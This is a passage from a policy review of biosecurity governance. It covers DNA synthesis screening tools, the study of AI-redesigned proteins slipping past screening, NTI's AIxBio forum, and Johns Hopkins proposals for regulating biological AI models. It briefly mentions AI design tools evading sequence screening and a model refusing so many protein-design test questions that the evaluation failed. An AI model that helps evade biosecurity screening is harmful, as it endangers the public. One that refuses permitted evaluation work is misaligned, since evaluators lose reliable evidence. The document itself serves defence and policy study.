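Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages of IBBIS's free tool, the Common Mechanism. The tool first looks for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It then finds the organism whose DNA or protein is the closest match and checks whether that organism is on an international control list. If the match is a regulated bacterium or other nonviral organism, the tool also checks whether the gene has a harmless function, such as keeping an ordinary cell alive, and clears the order if it does.

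Some genes fall between these categories because they come from a regulated organism but nobody knows whether they contribute to disease. Wheeler and colleagues let the provider decide whether to investigate orders for these genes, depending on its resources and tolerance for risk. They expect such orders to be rare.

An employee then reviews each flagged order and the customer who placed it, as Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A virologist at a university with an approved project will usually get the order, perhaps after a phone call, but a customer with no traceable laboratory should not get it.

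The last step is to keep a record. Records can help investigators find out who ordered synthetic DNA that was misused, and they let an auditor check that the provider did what it claims. GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks the US Congress to require both.

### What the checks cost

Hardly any customers are dangerous, so reviewers spend almost all their time on legitimate orders. In an invented example, a provider receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people who should not get what they asked for. The software flags 1% of orders, or 1,000. These include nine of the ten bad ones, a true-positive rate of 90%, and the other 991 come from legitimate customers. If each review costs $150 in expert time, the provider spends $150,000 a year, or about $16,700 for every order it rightly refuses.

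Spread over all 100,000 orders, the reviews cost $1.50 per order. If an average order sells for $200 and earns a profit of $10, a rival that skips the reviews can charge $1.50 less and earn just as much. At a flag rate of 4%, the cost rises to $6 per order, more than half the profit. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes requires turning down a sale.

How often a screening tool flags orders depends heavily on how carefully its makers prune their list. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) ran SecureDNA, their free screening system, on more than 150,000 sequences from providers in the United States, Europe and China. About 4% matched the full list. After the researchers set aside matches to pieces that also occur in harmless genes and to parts that laboratories use every day, 0.86% remained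 flagged. The system would have denied 0.41% of all the sequences and let the other flagged sequences through with an alert.

Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, because every gene that the system denied was closely related to the hazard it matched. But a correct match can still come from a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine laboratory that orders a gene from a dangerous virus. Even software that recognised every sequence perfectly could therefore still leave the provider in the example with hundreds of reviews.

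Better software weakens the argument that screening is too expensive. According to an early SecureDNA project page, the cost of having experts examine false alarms had deterred some providers. Baum and colleagues later estimated that their system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. At the illustrative $150 per review, examining those orders would cost the entire industry at most about $5.5 million a year. The estimate comes from the system's developers and excludes orders that only trigger an alert, but the industry could afford even several times that amount if every provider had to pay its share.

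*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner column, points out that the American companies that lead in security also have the largest market shares. So skipping the checks has not, so far, let a company take over the market. Large companies can spread the cost of software and specialist staff over many orders, and their customers may value a careful supplier. A small provider with thin margins is probably more tempted to skip the checks, and an attacker needs only one provider that does.

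### A trade group and two foundations

| | IGSC | IBBIS | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Consortium led by industry | Swiss foundation that grew out of NTI | Swiss nonprofit foundation |
| Money | No budget for its pathogen database in 2024 | Philanthropic grants | Philanthropic grants, no government money |
| Tool | Shared protocol and pathogen database | Common Mechanism, which runs on a provider's own computers | Encrypted screening through online servers |
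| Reach | Members handle an estimated 80% of global synthesis | Users in the United States, the EU and China | Tested on orders from the United States, Europe and China |

Of the three, the IGSC has by far the widest reach but the least infrastructure. Its founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, lists five components that every member agrees to apply, beginning with a check of the complete sequence of every gene order. The protocol doesn't supply the software to carry these out. Wheeler and colleagues noted in 2024 that the consortium had no full-time employees.

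The consortium also has little means of enforcing the protocol. Before joining, a provider has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found in 2022 that the consortium didn't require retesting afterwards. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

EBRC has tried to find out how well providers keep to it. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to test providers in 2024 and 2025, using customers with different attributes and sequences with different levels of risk. This tests providers better than running sequences through software, because an employee can approve whatever an excellent tool flags. EBRC also worked with the US standards institute NIST on EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report on screening standards.

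IBBIS exists partly because the IGSC had no screening tool to give newcomers. In 2020 a working group organised by NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed a free tool and an international body to maintain it. NTI then assembled experts from four continents to guide the design. IBBIS launched at the Munich Security Conference in 2024 (Ravelo, 2024, *New firm to fight biosecurity threats*). Wheeler and colleagues explain that the new body needed to be international because the good screening tools funded by the US government were subject to export controls and linked to American defence and intelligence agencies, which made it hard for other countries to use them or fully trust them.

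SecureDNA's developers had similar concerns and took no government money "to preserve international neutrality". Their donors included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and an anonymous philanthropist from mainland China.

The two free tools take opposite approaches to secrecy. A provider that uses SecureDNA cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with the help of several separate servers, none of which can read it. The central database holds hazards scrambled in the same way, so the system can find a match without revealing what the customer ordered. The provider then receives an acceptance, an alert or a denial, along with a signed and dated certificate that it can keep as proof of the check. Scientists could also add a newly discovered threat to the database without making it public. All the hazards in the 2024 version were already public, so the developers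 had not yet used this feature.

IBBIS publishes its code and databases, so anyone can check what the Common Mechanism flags and why, and customers' sequences never leave the provider's building. But IBBIS says it has been reluctant to screen for "non-obvious" sequences, presumably because an open list of them would be an information hazard. Because providers run the software themselves, IBBIS also can't make sure they install updates, whereas SecureDNA can update its central database for everyone at once.

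Both foundations are preparing for benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. No employee reviews those orders, so the software's screening result has to be final. IBBIS reports that three manufacturers are interested in its tool because it works offline.

Money is a more immediate problem for IBBIS. The foundation is asking for between $206,000 and $420,500 for the next year of work on the Common Mechanism, which is very little for a tool it hopes will become a global baseline. The smaller sum would keep one full-time developer. Without new funding, IBBIS plans to put the tool into "maintenance mode" in November 2026. IBBIS has a reason to stress the need in a fundraising appeal, but a screening tool that nobody improves will become steadily less effective as design tools get better.

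### Checking the customer

A provider can't determine from a sequence match whether the buyer should have the DNA, so it has to assess the buyer, as banks do in their "know your customer" checks. Gammack says this assessment can come down to subjective judgement, and he wants objective standards that an auditor can check. According to GCBR Organization Updates, the fund Sentinel Bio is paying EBRC and IBBIS to develop such a standard.

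SecureDNA moves the decision to someone who knows the laboratory. A biosafety officer, the person responsible for safe laboratory work at an institution, approves a list of organisms that a research group may work with. Members of the group then attach a digital token to their orders, and the system lets through the sequences on their list. It also notifies the group's leader, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. This would spare providers many phone calls and researchers the delay. But it would make the biosafety officer the weak point, so the scheme needs a way to identify officers who approve too much.

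The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has published research on using AI to help verify customers. This could make each check cheaper, but an AI system that searches for evidence about a customer can mistake a convincing web page for proof of a real laboratory. Tests of such a system would need to measure how often it wrongly approves a customer as well as how much time it saves.

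These services are hard to sell. SafelyBio, a start-up that screens customers for DNA providers, says providers see the check as a cost with no commercial benefit and may not adopt it without regulation. The same undercutting problem explains why both a start-up and an established DNA maker want binding rules.

BioTrust, which Sentinel Bio incubated, builds identity checks for AI developers instead of DNA providers. When a user asks for help with risky virology, a developer, much like a DNA provider, has to judge whether that person is a scientist with a good reason to know. If BioTrust succeeds, developers could give verified scientists fuller answers and refuse other people more firmly.

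### The October 2025 study of AI-redesigned proteins

Screening by comparison works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one already in the database. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI could evade this kind of screening. They used open-source protein-design tools to change the sequences of proteins of concern while keeping their predicted structures the same. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* compares this to paraphrasing a text. The screening tools that providers were using could not reliably detect the altered versions.

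The team handled the result the way security companies handle a newly discovered software flaw. For ten months it worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers on a repair, and it delayed publication until providers had widely adopted the repair. *Science* published the study in October 2025. Wittmann and colleagues report that the repaired tools were much better at detecting the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

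The experiment took place entirely on computers, and a protein that keeps its predicted shape may still not function. The study therefore shows that the software failed to flag some designs, but not how many of the designs would have been harmful. The people who reported on the repair also did part of it, since *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page on the study, lists authors from companies that make DNA and screening tools. Only they could fix those tools, so it made sense to involve them, but an independent test would be more convincing.

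By IBBIS's own figures, the current version of the Common Mechanism catches more than 97% of AI-redesigned proteins and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of redesigned sequences. That leaves up to 3% of dangerous designs undetected, and the figures cover only altered versions of known proteins. An entirely new protein has no relatives in any database to match it against. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a patchwork of "case-by-case decisions" among companies that receive orders resembling nothing in nature.

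The study's data and code were an information hazard. The government agencies and biosecurity experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish, and some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work. The solution, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, was managed access through IBBIS. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The material is divided into several tiers by how hazardous it is. Under the plan, material can be released once it is no longer risky, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes.

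Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run this system permanently. IBBIS therefore has lasting funds to control access to the evidence that screening tools can fail, but not to keep improving its own tool, the Common Mechanism. IBBIS also took part in the study, and a researcher who wants the data to criticise the Common Mechanism must apply to IBBIS. The expert committee offers some protection against bias, and publishing the number of requests it refuses would offer more.

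### Matching sequences or predicting function

Gammack and others conclude that screening has to check what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. Fourth Eon Bio, which Sentinel Bio also supports, is building tools to do this. It plans to work with IBBIS and Microsoft to test the limits of the current matching method on AI-designed proteins.

Predicting function could help catch dangerous proteins whose sequences have been rewritten, because they must still do something dangerous. But the predictions also need to be accurate on ordinary orders. In the earlier example, a function predictor that wrongly flagged just 1% of the 100,000 orders would double the number of reviews. Providers would then have to spend more or approve flagged orders with less care, and the gain in detection could disappear.

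Baum and colleagues expect AI design to gradually undermine their own system, and they doubt that function prediction alone can solve the problem. They suggest that developers control access to protein-design tools and log hazardous designs, so that screeners know what to look for. That would help only with tools whose use somebody can monitor, and many design tools are already open source. For now, it seems best to combine matching with function prediction, using prediction only for orders that don't closely match anything harmless. Reviewers would then get extra work only where matching is least useful.

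### One shared tool or a market

IBBIS argues for free tools because a company that doesn't screen is more likely to start if the software costs nothing. It also warns that commercial products may be designed mainly to meet regulations and miss more speculative threats. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, instead recommends expanding the American industry of outside companies that sell screening. Her employer, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists both free software and commercial products, such as UltraSEQ from the research contractor Battelle.

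A market in screening tools gives several teams a reason to improve their products and keeps a flaw in one from exposing every provider. But it also lets a provider choose whichever product flags the fewest orders. A shared tool avoids that problem but depends on whoever maintains it, and the Common Mechanism's finances show how risky that dependence can be.

The dispute matters less if every tool has to pass the same test. Providers could then choose any tool that passed, and a tool that flagged too little would fail. Wheeler and colleagues designed the Common Mechanism so that companies could replace parts of it with their own databases and methods. Hopkins wants the United States to build on NIST's benchmarks for screening tools. However, any such test requires someone to decide what counts as a sequence of concern.

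### Who defines a sequence of concern

In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026), Alexanian, Beal and colleagues ran 1.1 million test sequences through four screening systems, which agreed on more than 80% of them. Agreement on everyday orders should be higher, because the test set included many hard cases, such as harmless relatives of controlled pathogens.

The researchers then consulted stakeholders and wrote rules for deciding disputed cases involving human viruses with pandemic potential, controlled toxins and some important classes of low-risk gene. The rules reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% among controlled viruses but by only 10.7% overall. If the systems had originally disagreed on 20% of the collection, they would still disagree on about 18% of it. Agreement is best for the sequences where a mistake could do the most harm, which is the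 right place to start, but a regulator could not yet use these rules for all sequences.

Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell DNA, and others for companies that sell screening tools. In November 2025 IBBIS started a standards consortium to continue this kind of work with industry. Supporters of industry-led standards say that governments don't have the staff to assess risk sequence by sequence, and that security officials tend to be overcautious. Both points are plausible, but every extra flag costs a DNA seller money, so these companies have an interest in keeping the list of flagged sequences short. Hopkins names regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, as one of the main problems for American policy.

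Governments influence screening lists through export controls. The Common Mechanism's original list contained only sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. That makes the list easy to defend in any country, but it will miss threats that officials haven't yet listed. SecureDNA's database is broader and includes viruses that scientists have described as potential pandemic pathogens, whether or not any government controls them. A broader list catches more threats but requires more reviews, so choosing one partly means deciding how much to inconvenience legitimate researchers, and companies and tool makers shouldn't decide that alone.

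The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers a forum that neither industry nor any one government controls. Its standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, already covers sequence and customer screening, but Peresson (2025) says in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a set of IBBIS slides, that it gives "few details". The Institute for Standardization of Serbia describes a further ISO document that would supply many of the missing details, including how to identify sequences of concern, when to look beyond official lists and how to handle benchtop machines. Its intended users include auditors, who would have more specific things to check than a provider's statement that it screens.

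## Convening governments, companies and scientists: NTI

The biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) brings together people who rarely meet, helps them agree on a text or a plan, and then hands the work to a new organization or a government. IBBIS, which maintains one of the free screening tools, began as an NTI project in this way. NTI doesn't test models or check DNA orders itself. Its success depends on what others do after its meetings, so its work is harder to evaluate than a laboratory trial or a piece of software.

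### How the AIxBio Global Forum began

In a 2023 report, NTI recommended an international forum on AI and biology. It held a scoping meeting on January 11, 2024, and argued that no international body could coordinate the scattered efforts to reduce the risks (NTI 2024). The first full meeting took place online that April. According to NTI, attendees included representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. One participant said that countries without advanced AI also have a stake, because they would face the risks without investing in AI but would have to invest to get the benefits.

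To decide what kind of body the Global Forum should be, NTI compared seven existing organizations in *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024). The United Nations aviation agency has 193 member countries and authority, but it takes an average of two years to write a standard. IBBIS can move faster but may have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations. NTI prioritized speed, and it also doubted that governments would agree on a new UN body. It wanted the Global Forum to become independent, with its own staff, within two to three years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In August 2026, the Global Forum was still an NTI project.

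The Global Forum has more than 25 members, and NTI names the 19 who agreed to be listed. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), and universities in Singapore, India, Nigeria, Jordan and China. The only government agency listed is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, although some of the unnamed members may be government officials.

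Two working groups do the technical work, one on biological design tools and the other on assessing risks and future developments. More than 50 experts attended their first meetings in autumn 2024. Teran, in *NTI*, describes a project discussed in the design-tools group to set standards for recording how someone used a tool to produce a sequence. A DNA provider could then check that record when deciding whether to fill an order. This would help with new designs that resemble nothing in a screening database, a problem Baum and colleagues raised, but only if toolmakers keep the records and customers can't easily remove them.

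### What the 2025 statement asks for

In July 2025 the Global Forum published a statement signed by more than 35 experts, and 43 people have now signed it. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Many others, such as Kevin Esvelt, Steph Guerra and Dan Hendrycks, were already working on these risks. Only one signatory, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, lists a leading AI developer as an employer.

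Most of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes how AI could make attacks easier and more harmful, and weaken defences such as DNA screening. The signatories think that, without enough safeguards, AI tools could make it possible to design pathogens worse than those in nature "within the next few years".

In a one-sentence request, the signatories ask governments, companies, universities, donors and civil society to cooperate on rules, technical safeguards and other ways to make AI in biology safer without losing its benefits. They make no separate requests of individual groups.

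The more specific requests are NTI's own, and the signatories did not sign them. In NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, NTI recommends that:

- governments and private funders pay for safeguards on biological AI tools;
- life-science funders, public and private, consider safety and security when they choose projects;
- governments encourage the use of proven safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

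NTI makes no recommendations specifically for AI companies or working scientists, and it gives no deadlines, sums of money or minimum standards, so a minister could endorse both documents without changing anything.

An open letter from scientists on AI in the life sciences is an example of a stronger text. The Decoder reports that its signatories, 131 at the time, committed to buying synthetic DNA only from providers that perform standardized safety checks. Unlike a promise to work together, this commitment can be checked against a signatory's orders.

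The 2025 statement can help make the concern harder to dismiss as purely Western, because four of its signatories work at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. NTI used the statement this way in Geneva, at a 90-minute lunchtime event it organised during talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025)). The event presented the subject to diplomats but didn't commit them to anything.

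### The horizon scans

NTI plans to publish a *horizon scan*, a review of recent and expected developments, every six months. Nikki Teran, a consultant, writes the scans for the Global Forum. The first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, draws on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts. Because nobody has to sign a scan, it can include disagreements that a joint statement would leave out. For example, some of the experts thought AI models of whole genomes were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming.

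The second edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes steady, incremental progress in biological AI tools. A new version of a leading protein-design tool was about ten times faster than the last, but large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. AI agents that write code had made computational biology easier. Laboratory automation had advanced less than some people expected. Companies were keeping more of their data private, which may limit misuse but makes it harder for outsiders to see what models trained on it can do. Teran considered policy changes more consequential than most of the technical ones, especially a US Senate bill from February 2026 that would make DNA screening mandatory. She later added a section on two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and called them a step change.

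Several experts complained to Teran that the field had produced many test results without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. A government that learns a model scored 54% on a virology test can't judge whether to restrict it unless someone has decided what score is too high. The complaint is mostly fair. Developers have thresholds, but they have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant".

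The scans' predictions are less useful than their descriptions. They come without probabilities, so their accuracy will be hard to judge later. The timing also differs between the scan and its summary. In the scan, Teran expects continuous cycles of AI design, automated testing and retraining to emerge in two to five years, with gains that build on one another and are hard to reverse. In her summary for NTI's website, Teran (2026) anticipates "closed-loop discovery systems" with the same kind of gains "in the coming months". She may have had slightly different systems in mind, but people who read only the summary will get a much more urgent warning.

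### Comparing tests across four jurisdictions

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, started a working group for people who test AI models' biological abilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SecureBio gives technical input. Testers in these places have had little contact with one another, and their results for the same model can appear to conflict because they tested it in different ways. For example, a model may score differently at "high" reasoning effort than at "max", and testers don't always report the setting.

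NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes plans for a shared reporting template that would cover the system tested, the procedure, the uncertainty and the decision the result is meant to inform. The group also wants to separate three kinds of evidence that readers often confuse:

| Type of study | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
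| Capability evaluation | How well a model does on particular tasks | Whether a person could use that ability to cause harm |
| Safeguard evaluation | Whether certain controls work in the version tested | Whether the model lacks the dangerous ability |
| Uplift study | How much AI changes what the participants can do | Whether other people in other conditions would gain as much |

None of these tests measures biological risk directly. A low score is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the testers got the model's best performance. SecureBio's protein-design test of GPT-5.5 did not meet that condition, because the model refused too many of the questions.

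The group also plans an exercise in which every participant considers the same test result and decides what to do about safeguards, deployment and release. If their decisions differ, the organizers will try to work out whether participants read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or were willing to accept different amounts of risk. Of all the Global Forum's projects, this comes closest to addressing the complaint in the Spring scan. It could show how much the organizations disagree and why, though it won't set a limit on risk.

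The group's rules limit what it can learn. Participants may discuss only information that is already public, and the group won't audit or certify anyone's tests. It meets by invitation, doesn't publish its membership and follows the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The group has good reasons to be cautious. In the Winter scan, Teran reported growing concern that export controls might apply to model evaluations, so American and Chinese testers could get into legal trouble by exchanging unpublished results. Such an exchange could also spread dangerous information. But developers publish little detail about the tests that most resemble a real attack, so the group can't compare the results that matter most.

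### Reviewing research before paying for it

NTI has also tried to influence research through the people who fund it. A funder can change or reject a risky project before it starts, but many have no process for identifying risky projects. In June 2024 NTI and CEPI launched the *International Bio Funders Compact*, whose five commitments include reviewing safety and security before awarding a grant, checking on researchers afterwards and making a named person or team responsible.

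NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* gives funders a way to carry out the first of these. It applies only to proposals that have already passed scientific review, which saves time. A quick screen picks out the few that could lead to widespread harm, and the funder assesses those in detail. Such work should go ahead only if the researchers can show that:

- they will do it safely and responsibly;
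- they have minimised the remaining risk;
- the public will benefit substantially and soon, with a plausible plan to share the benefits fairly;
- no safer research could achieve the same thing.

The last condition is the most demanding because the funder must compare the proposal with other uses of the money. The final step is to agree on precautions with the researchers.

However, the guidance doesn't cover AI-assisted design that could lead to a physical product, such as an engineered organism, and it refers funders to other guidelines for purely computational projects. It would therefore be almost no help to a foundation deciding whether to pay for a new biological AI model. NTI says a separate framework for AI-assisted design is coming. Funders had discussed AI design tools in May 2025 at the second Bio Funders Forum, a meeting where they compare practices.

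Few funders have made the public commitment. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) describes "a growing coalition of funders", but in August 2026 NTI still listed only the three that signed at the launch: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio also funds NTI, so its signature is weak evidence of whether NTI can persuade outsiders. Other funders may use the guidance without signing, and the number that do would be a better measure of its influence than attendance at meetings.

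### The joint statement with a Chinese association

In November 2025 American and Chinese experts met in Beijing for a *Track II* dialogue, meaning talks between people who don't officially represent their governments. Three months later NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement with seven recommendations. NTI says the two organizations will continue the dialogue.

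In two recommendations on AI, NTI and the Chinese association call for joint international assessments of emerging biological risks, including those involving AI, and for investment in technical safeguards. They want national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life, and reaffirm their view that nobody should ever create such organisms. They also ask for mandatory screening of both DNA orders and customers.

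These last two requests are much more specific than anything in the 2025 statement. Two organizations may find it easier to agree on specifics than 43 people from many countries. They also made agreement easier by concentrating on misuse by "non-state actors" and letting each country design screening rules to fit its own laws. Their statement doesn't mention government weapons programmes, where trust between the two countries matters most.

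### Telling adoption from attendance

NTI's 2024 plan set a good standard for the Global Forum. It said the case for a permanent independent body would depend on showing that the forum can develop effective ways to reduce risk and that important stakeholders are adopting them. The number of members, signatories or countries represented doesn't show either. Citations are also weak evidence of adoption. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) cites NTI's 2023 report, which shows that the report reached people who work on health policy, but not that any of them changed a rule because of it.

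A new law would be much stronger evidence, although it is hard to know who deserves credit for one. Teran writes that the Senate's screening bill builds on "years of advocacy by NTI and partners". The US government later imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. DNA companies and several other organizations had also asked for mandatory screening, so NTI may have contributed without having been decisive.

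IBBIS is the best evidence that NTI's method can work, because DNA providers in several countries use its screening tool, and using a tool takes more effort than signing a statement. But IBBIS's funding problems show that handing a project to a new organization doesn't guarantee that the project will last.

This method predictably produces mild texts, since anyone who objects to a strong sentence can refuse to sign. The best defence of NTI is that the meetings are worth more than the documents, because they keep American and Chinese experts in contact when official cooperation is difficult. Teran calls Track II talks an effective channel, but she writes for NTI, and outsiders can't observe what the participants learn from each other. Some public evidence suggests that the contacts lead to further work. Brian Tse of Concordia AI was a member of the Global Forum and signed its 2025 statement,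 and his organization then helped NTI set up the working group on testing.

Anyone will be able to check whether Chinese and American developers use the reporting template in their published safety reports, which is one way to find out whether this contact makes people safer.

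## Drafting rules for biological AI models and data: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

NTI asks governments to support safeguards on biological AI tools, but its 2025 recommendations don't specify which tools need them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security works on that question. Its staff, who include doctors, scientists and lawyers, write mainly for American officials. The Center also runs a fellowship, and in 2020 it founded a steering committee on Capitol Hill where congressional offices can discuss pandemic policy. The committee had held more than 20 sessions by November 2023, according to *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, the Center director's testimony from that month.

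The Center usually defines a narrow danger, publishes the definition in a journal and then repeats it when officials ask for advice. For example, its researchers posted a list of worrying AI abilities as a preprint in June 2024 and published a two-page summary the next month. They used the list again that autumn, in their *Nature* article with RAND and in a response to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). *PLoS Computational Biology* published a revised version in May 2025, and one of its authors made the argument to Congress that December. The Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* page lists ten responses to government bodies between February 2024 and October 2025.

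This gives officials consistent advice, which is probably easier to act on. But the documents share authors and cite one another, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The capabilities of concern

Nobody can test a biological model for every possible misuse. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed concentrating tests on harms as large as a pandemic among people, animals or plants. They described how an AI model might make each kind of laboratory research that scientists already considered risky easier to do, and called these abilities *capabilities of concern*.

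The revised list, in Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), follows the two categories in the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research. Category 1 covers nine kinds of experimental result, such as a more poisonous toxin or a pathogen that is harder to detect. Category 2 covers four, all involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to assess both categories but to start with Category 2, because a transmissible pathogen, unlike a toxin, can spread beyond the people first exposed to it.

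A drug company might have a model that predicts how toxic a new molecule will be, to discard harmful candidates early. The same ability could help someone design a poison, so the model belongs in Category 1. A vaccine company might have one that predicts how a potential pandemic virus might change to evade immunity. That ability could help someone design a worse virus, so this model belongs in Category 2, and evaluators should test it first. The companies' good intentions don't affect the sorting, which depends only on what the models can do.

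Pannu and colleagues chose capabilities over a list of dangerous pathogens because biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a list can't include a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. They still consider lists useful for controlling physical samples. Lists are also much easier for developers to apply, because looking up a name takes less judgment than assessing a capability.

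The full set of capabilities is broader than the Center's phrase "narrow subset" suggests. Category 1, for example, includes using a pathogen's genome to model how the disease will spread, which could be ordinary public-health work. The proposal stays manageable because it gives priority to Category 2. Pannu and colleagues reported in 2025 that only one of their examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated.

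The Center wants developers to set thresholds in advance and link them to safeguards, but it doesn't propose any. Its most detailed advice on testing is in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), which recommends reusing tests that developers already run to measure how well their models work. For example, an evaluator can check a model's predictions for viral proteins against ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins.

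The Center advises against testing a biological model by asking it for dangerous designs, because the test itself might create a new hazard. It prefers harmless proxies. It also doubts that uplift trials would work for biological models on their own, because it is unclear what tools the comparison group should have.

Reusing performance tests takes little work, but a high score can mean that a model is useful, dangerous or both. The vaccine company's model would score high because it works as intended. A test can show that such a model needs controls, but someone still has to decide who may use it.

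### What happened to the compute threshold

*Compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a simpler criterion for deciding which models need attention. The White House's October 2023 executive order required developers to report any model trained using more than 10^23 operations and mainly biological sequence data. The threshold for general models was 10^26, a thousand times higher.

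A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of units of training data. By this rule, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion letters of DNA.

In its December 2024 response, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept the 10^23 threshold but made it one of three reasons to review a model. The other two were a developer's claim that the model had a capability of concern and training on highly sensitive biological data. In January 2025, the new administration revoked the executive order, which ended the reporting requirement. Pannu and colleagues noted in May 2025 that developers had since built genomic models above the threshold. In December 2025, Pannu gave Congress five recommendations, none of which was a compute threshold.

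Compute is a useful criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts and the largest models are generally the most capable, but it is a poor measure of danger. A huge model of plant genomes could exceed the threshold while a small model trained on sensitive virus data stayed far below it. The Center itself warned that the most dangerous biological models might not be the largest.

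Further training also adds little to a model's total compute. Training the example model on another billion letters of specialised data would take about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold, but could noticeably change what the model does. Better algorithms and chips also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Compute is adequate for selecting some models for initial review, as long as another rule covers the small ones.

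The Center's other two triggers also have problems. If a developer's claims can trigger a review, developers have a reason to claim less. A rule about training data works only if somebody can check what data a model was trained on, and the Center asked the government to develop tools for this.

### The AI Action Plan and the testimony to Congress

The Center sent the new administration its advice in March 2025, in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*. After the government published the plan, the Center issued *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which quotes or paraphrases the parts on biosecurity and comments briefly on them. The first provision it covers requires institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that robustly screen orders and customers. The guide is more useful for finding the few biosecurity provisions in a long plan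 than for assessing them.

That December Jassi Pannu, a doctor and senior scholar at the Center, testified to a House subcommittee on her own behalf. In Pannu (2025), *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, she asked Congress to:

- let CAISI define which few biological models pose risks to society;
- pay CAISI to track chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots used in biology;
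- have the White House science office write a framework for controlling biological data;
- make sure that new federal biosafety rules cover AI-designed agents and toxins;
- pass a law on gene synthesis.

She first asks for an official list of the capabilities of concern, which CAISI would revise at least every six months. That would be a big change for an agency that has mostly tested general chatbots. She also wants CAISI to develop tests for biological models and to link the results to required safeguards. For example, the rules might forbid publishing the weights of a model that could reliably design many kinds of working viruses.

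The biosafety request addresses a gap in existing federal guidelines, which assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change and can therefore judge the risk before starting. When a model generates the design, the scientist may not know how the design will behave. Pannu wants the rules to state when a human expert must review such a design.

### Five levels of biological data

The Center's other main idea is to control some of the data used to train biological models. In February 2026 its researchers and colleagues elsewhere proposed a five-level scheme, which *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. They argue that computing power and coding skill are now widely available, while biological data is still expensive and requires expertise to produce. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect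 biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets, which supports part of this argument.

Each Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) covers data that could teach a model something more dangerous than the level below:

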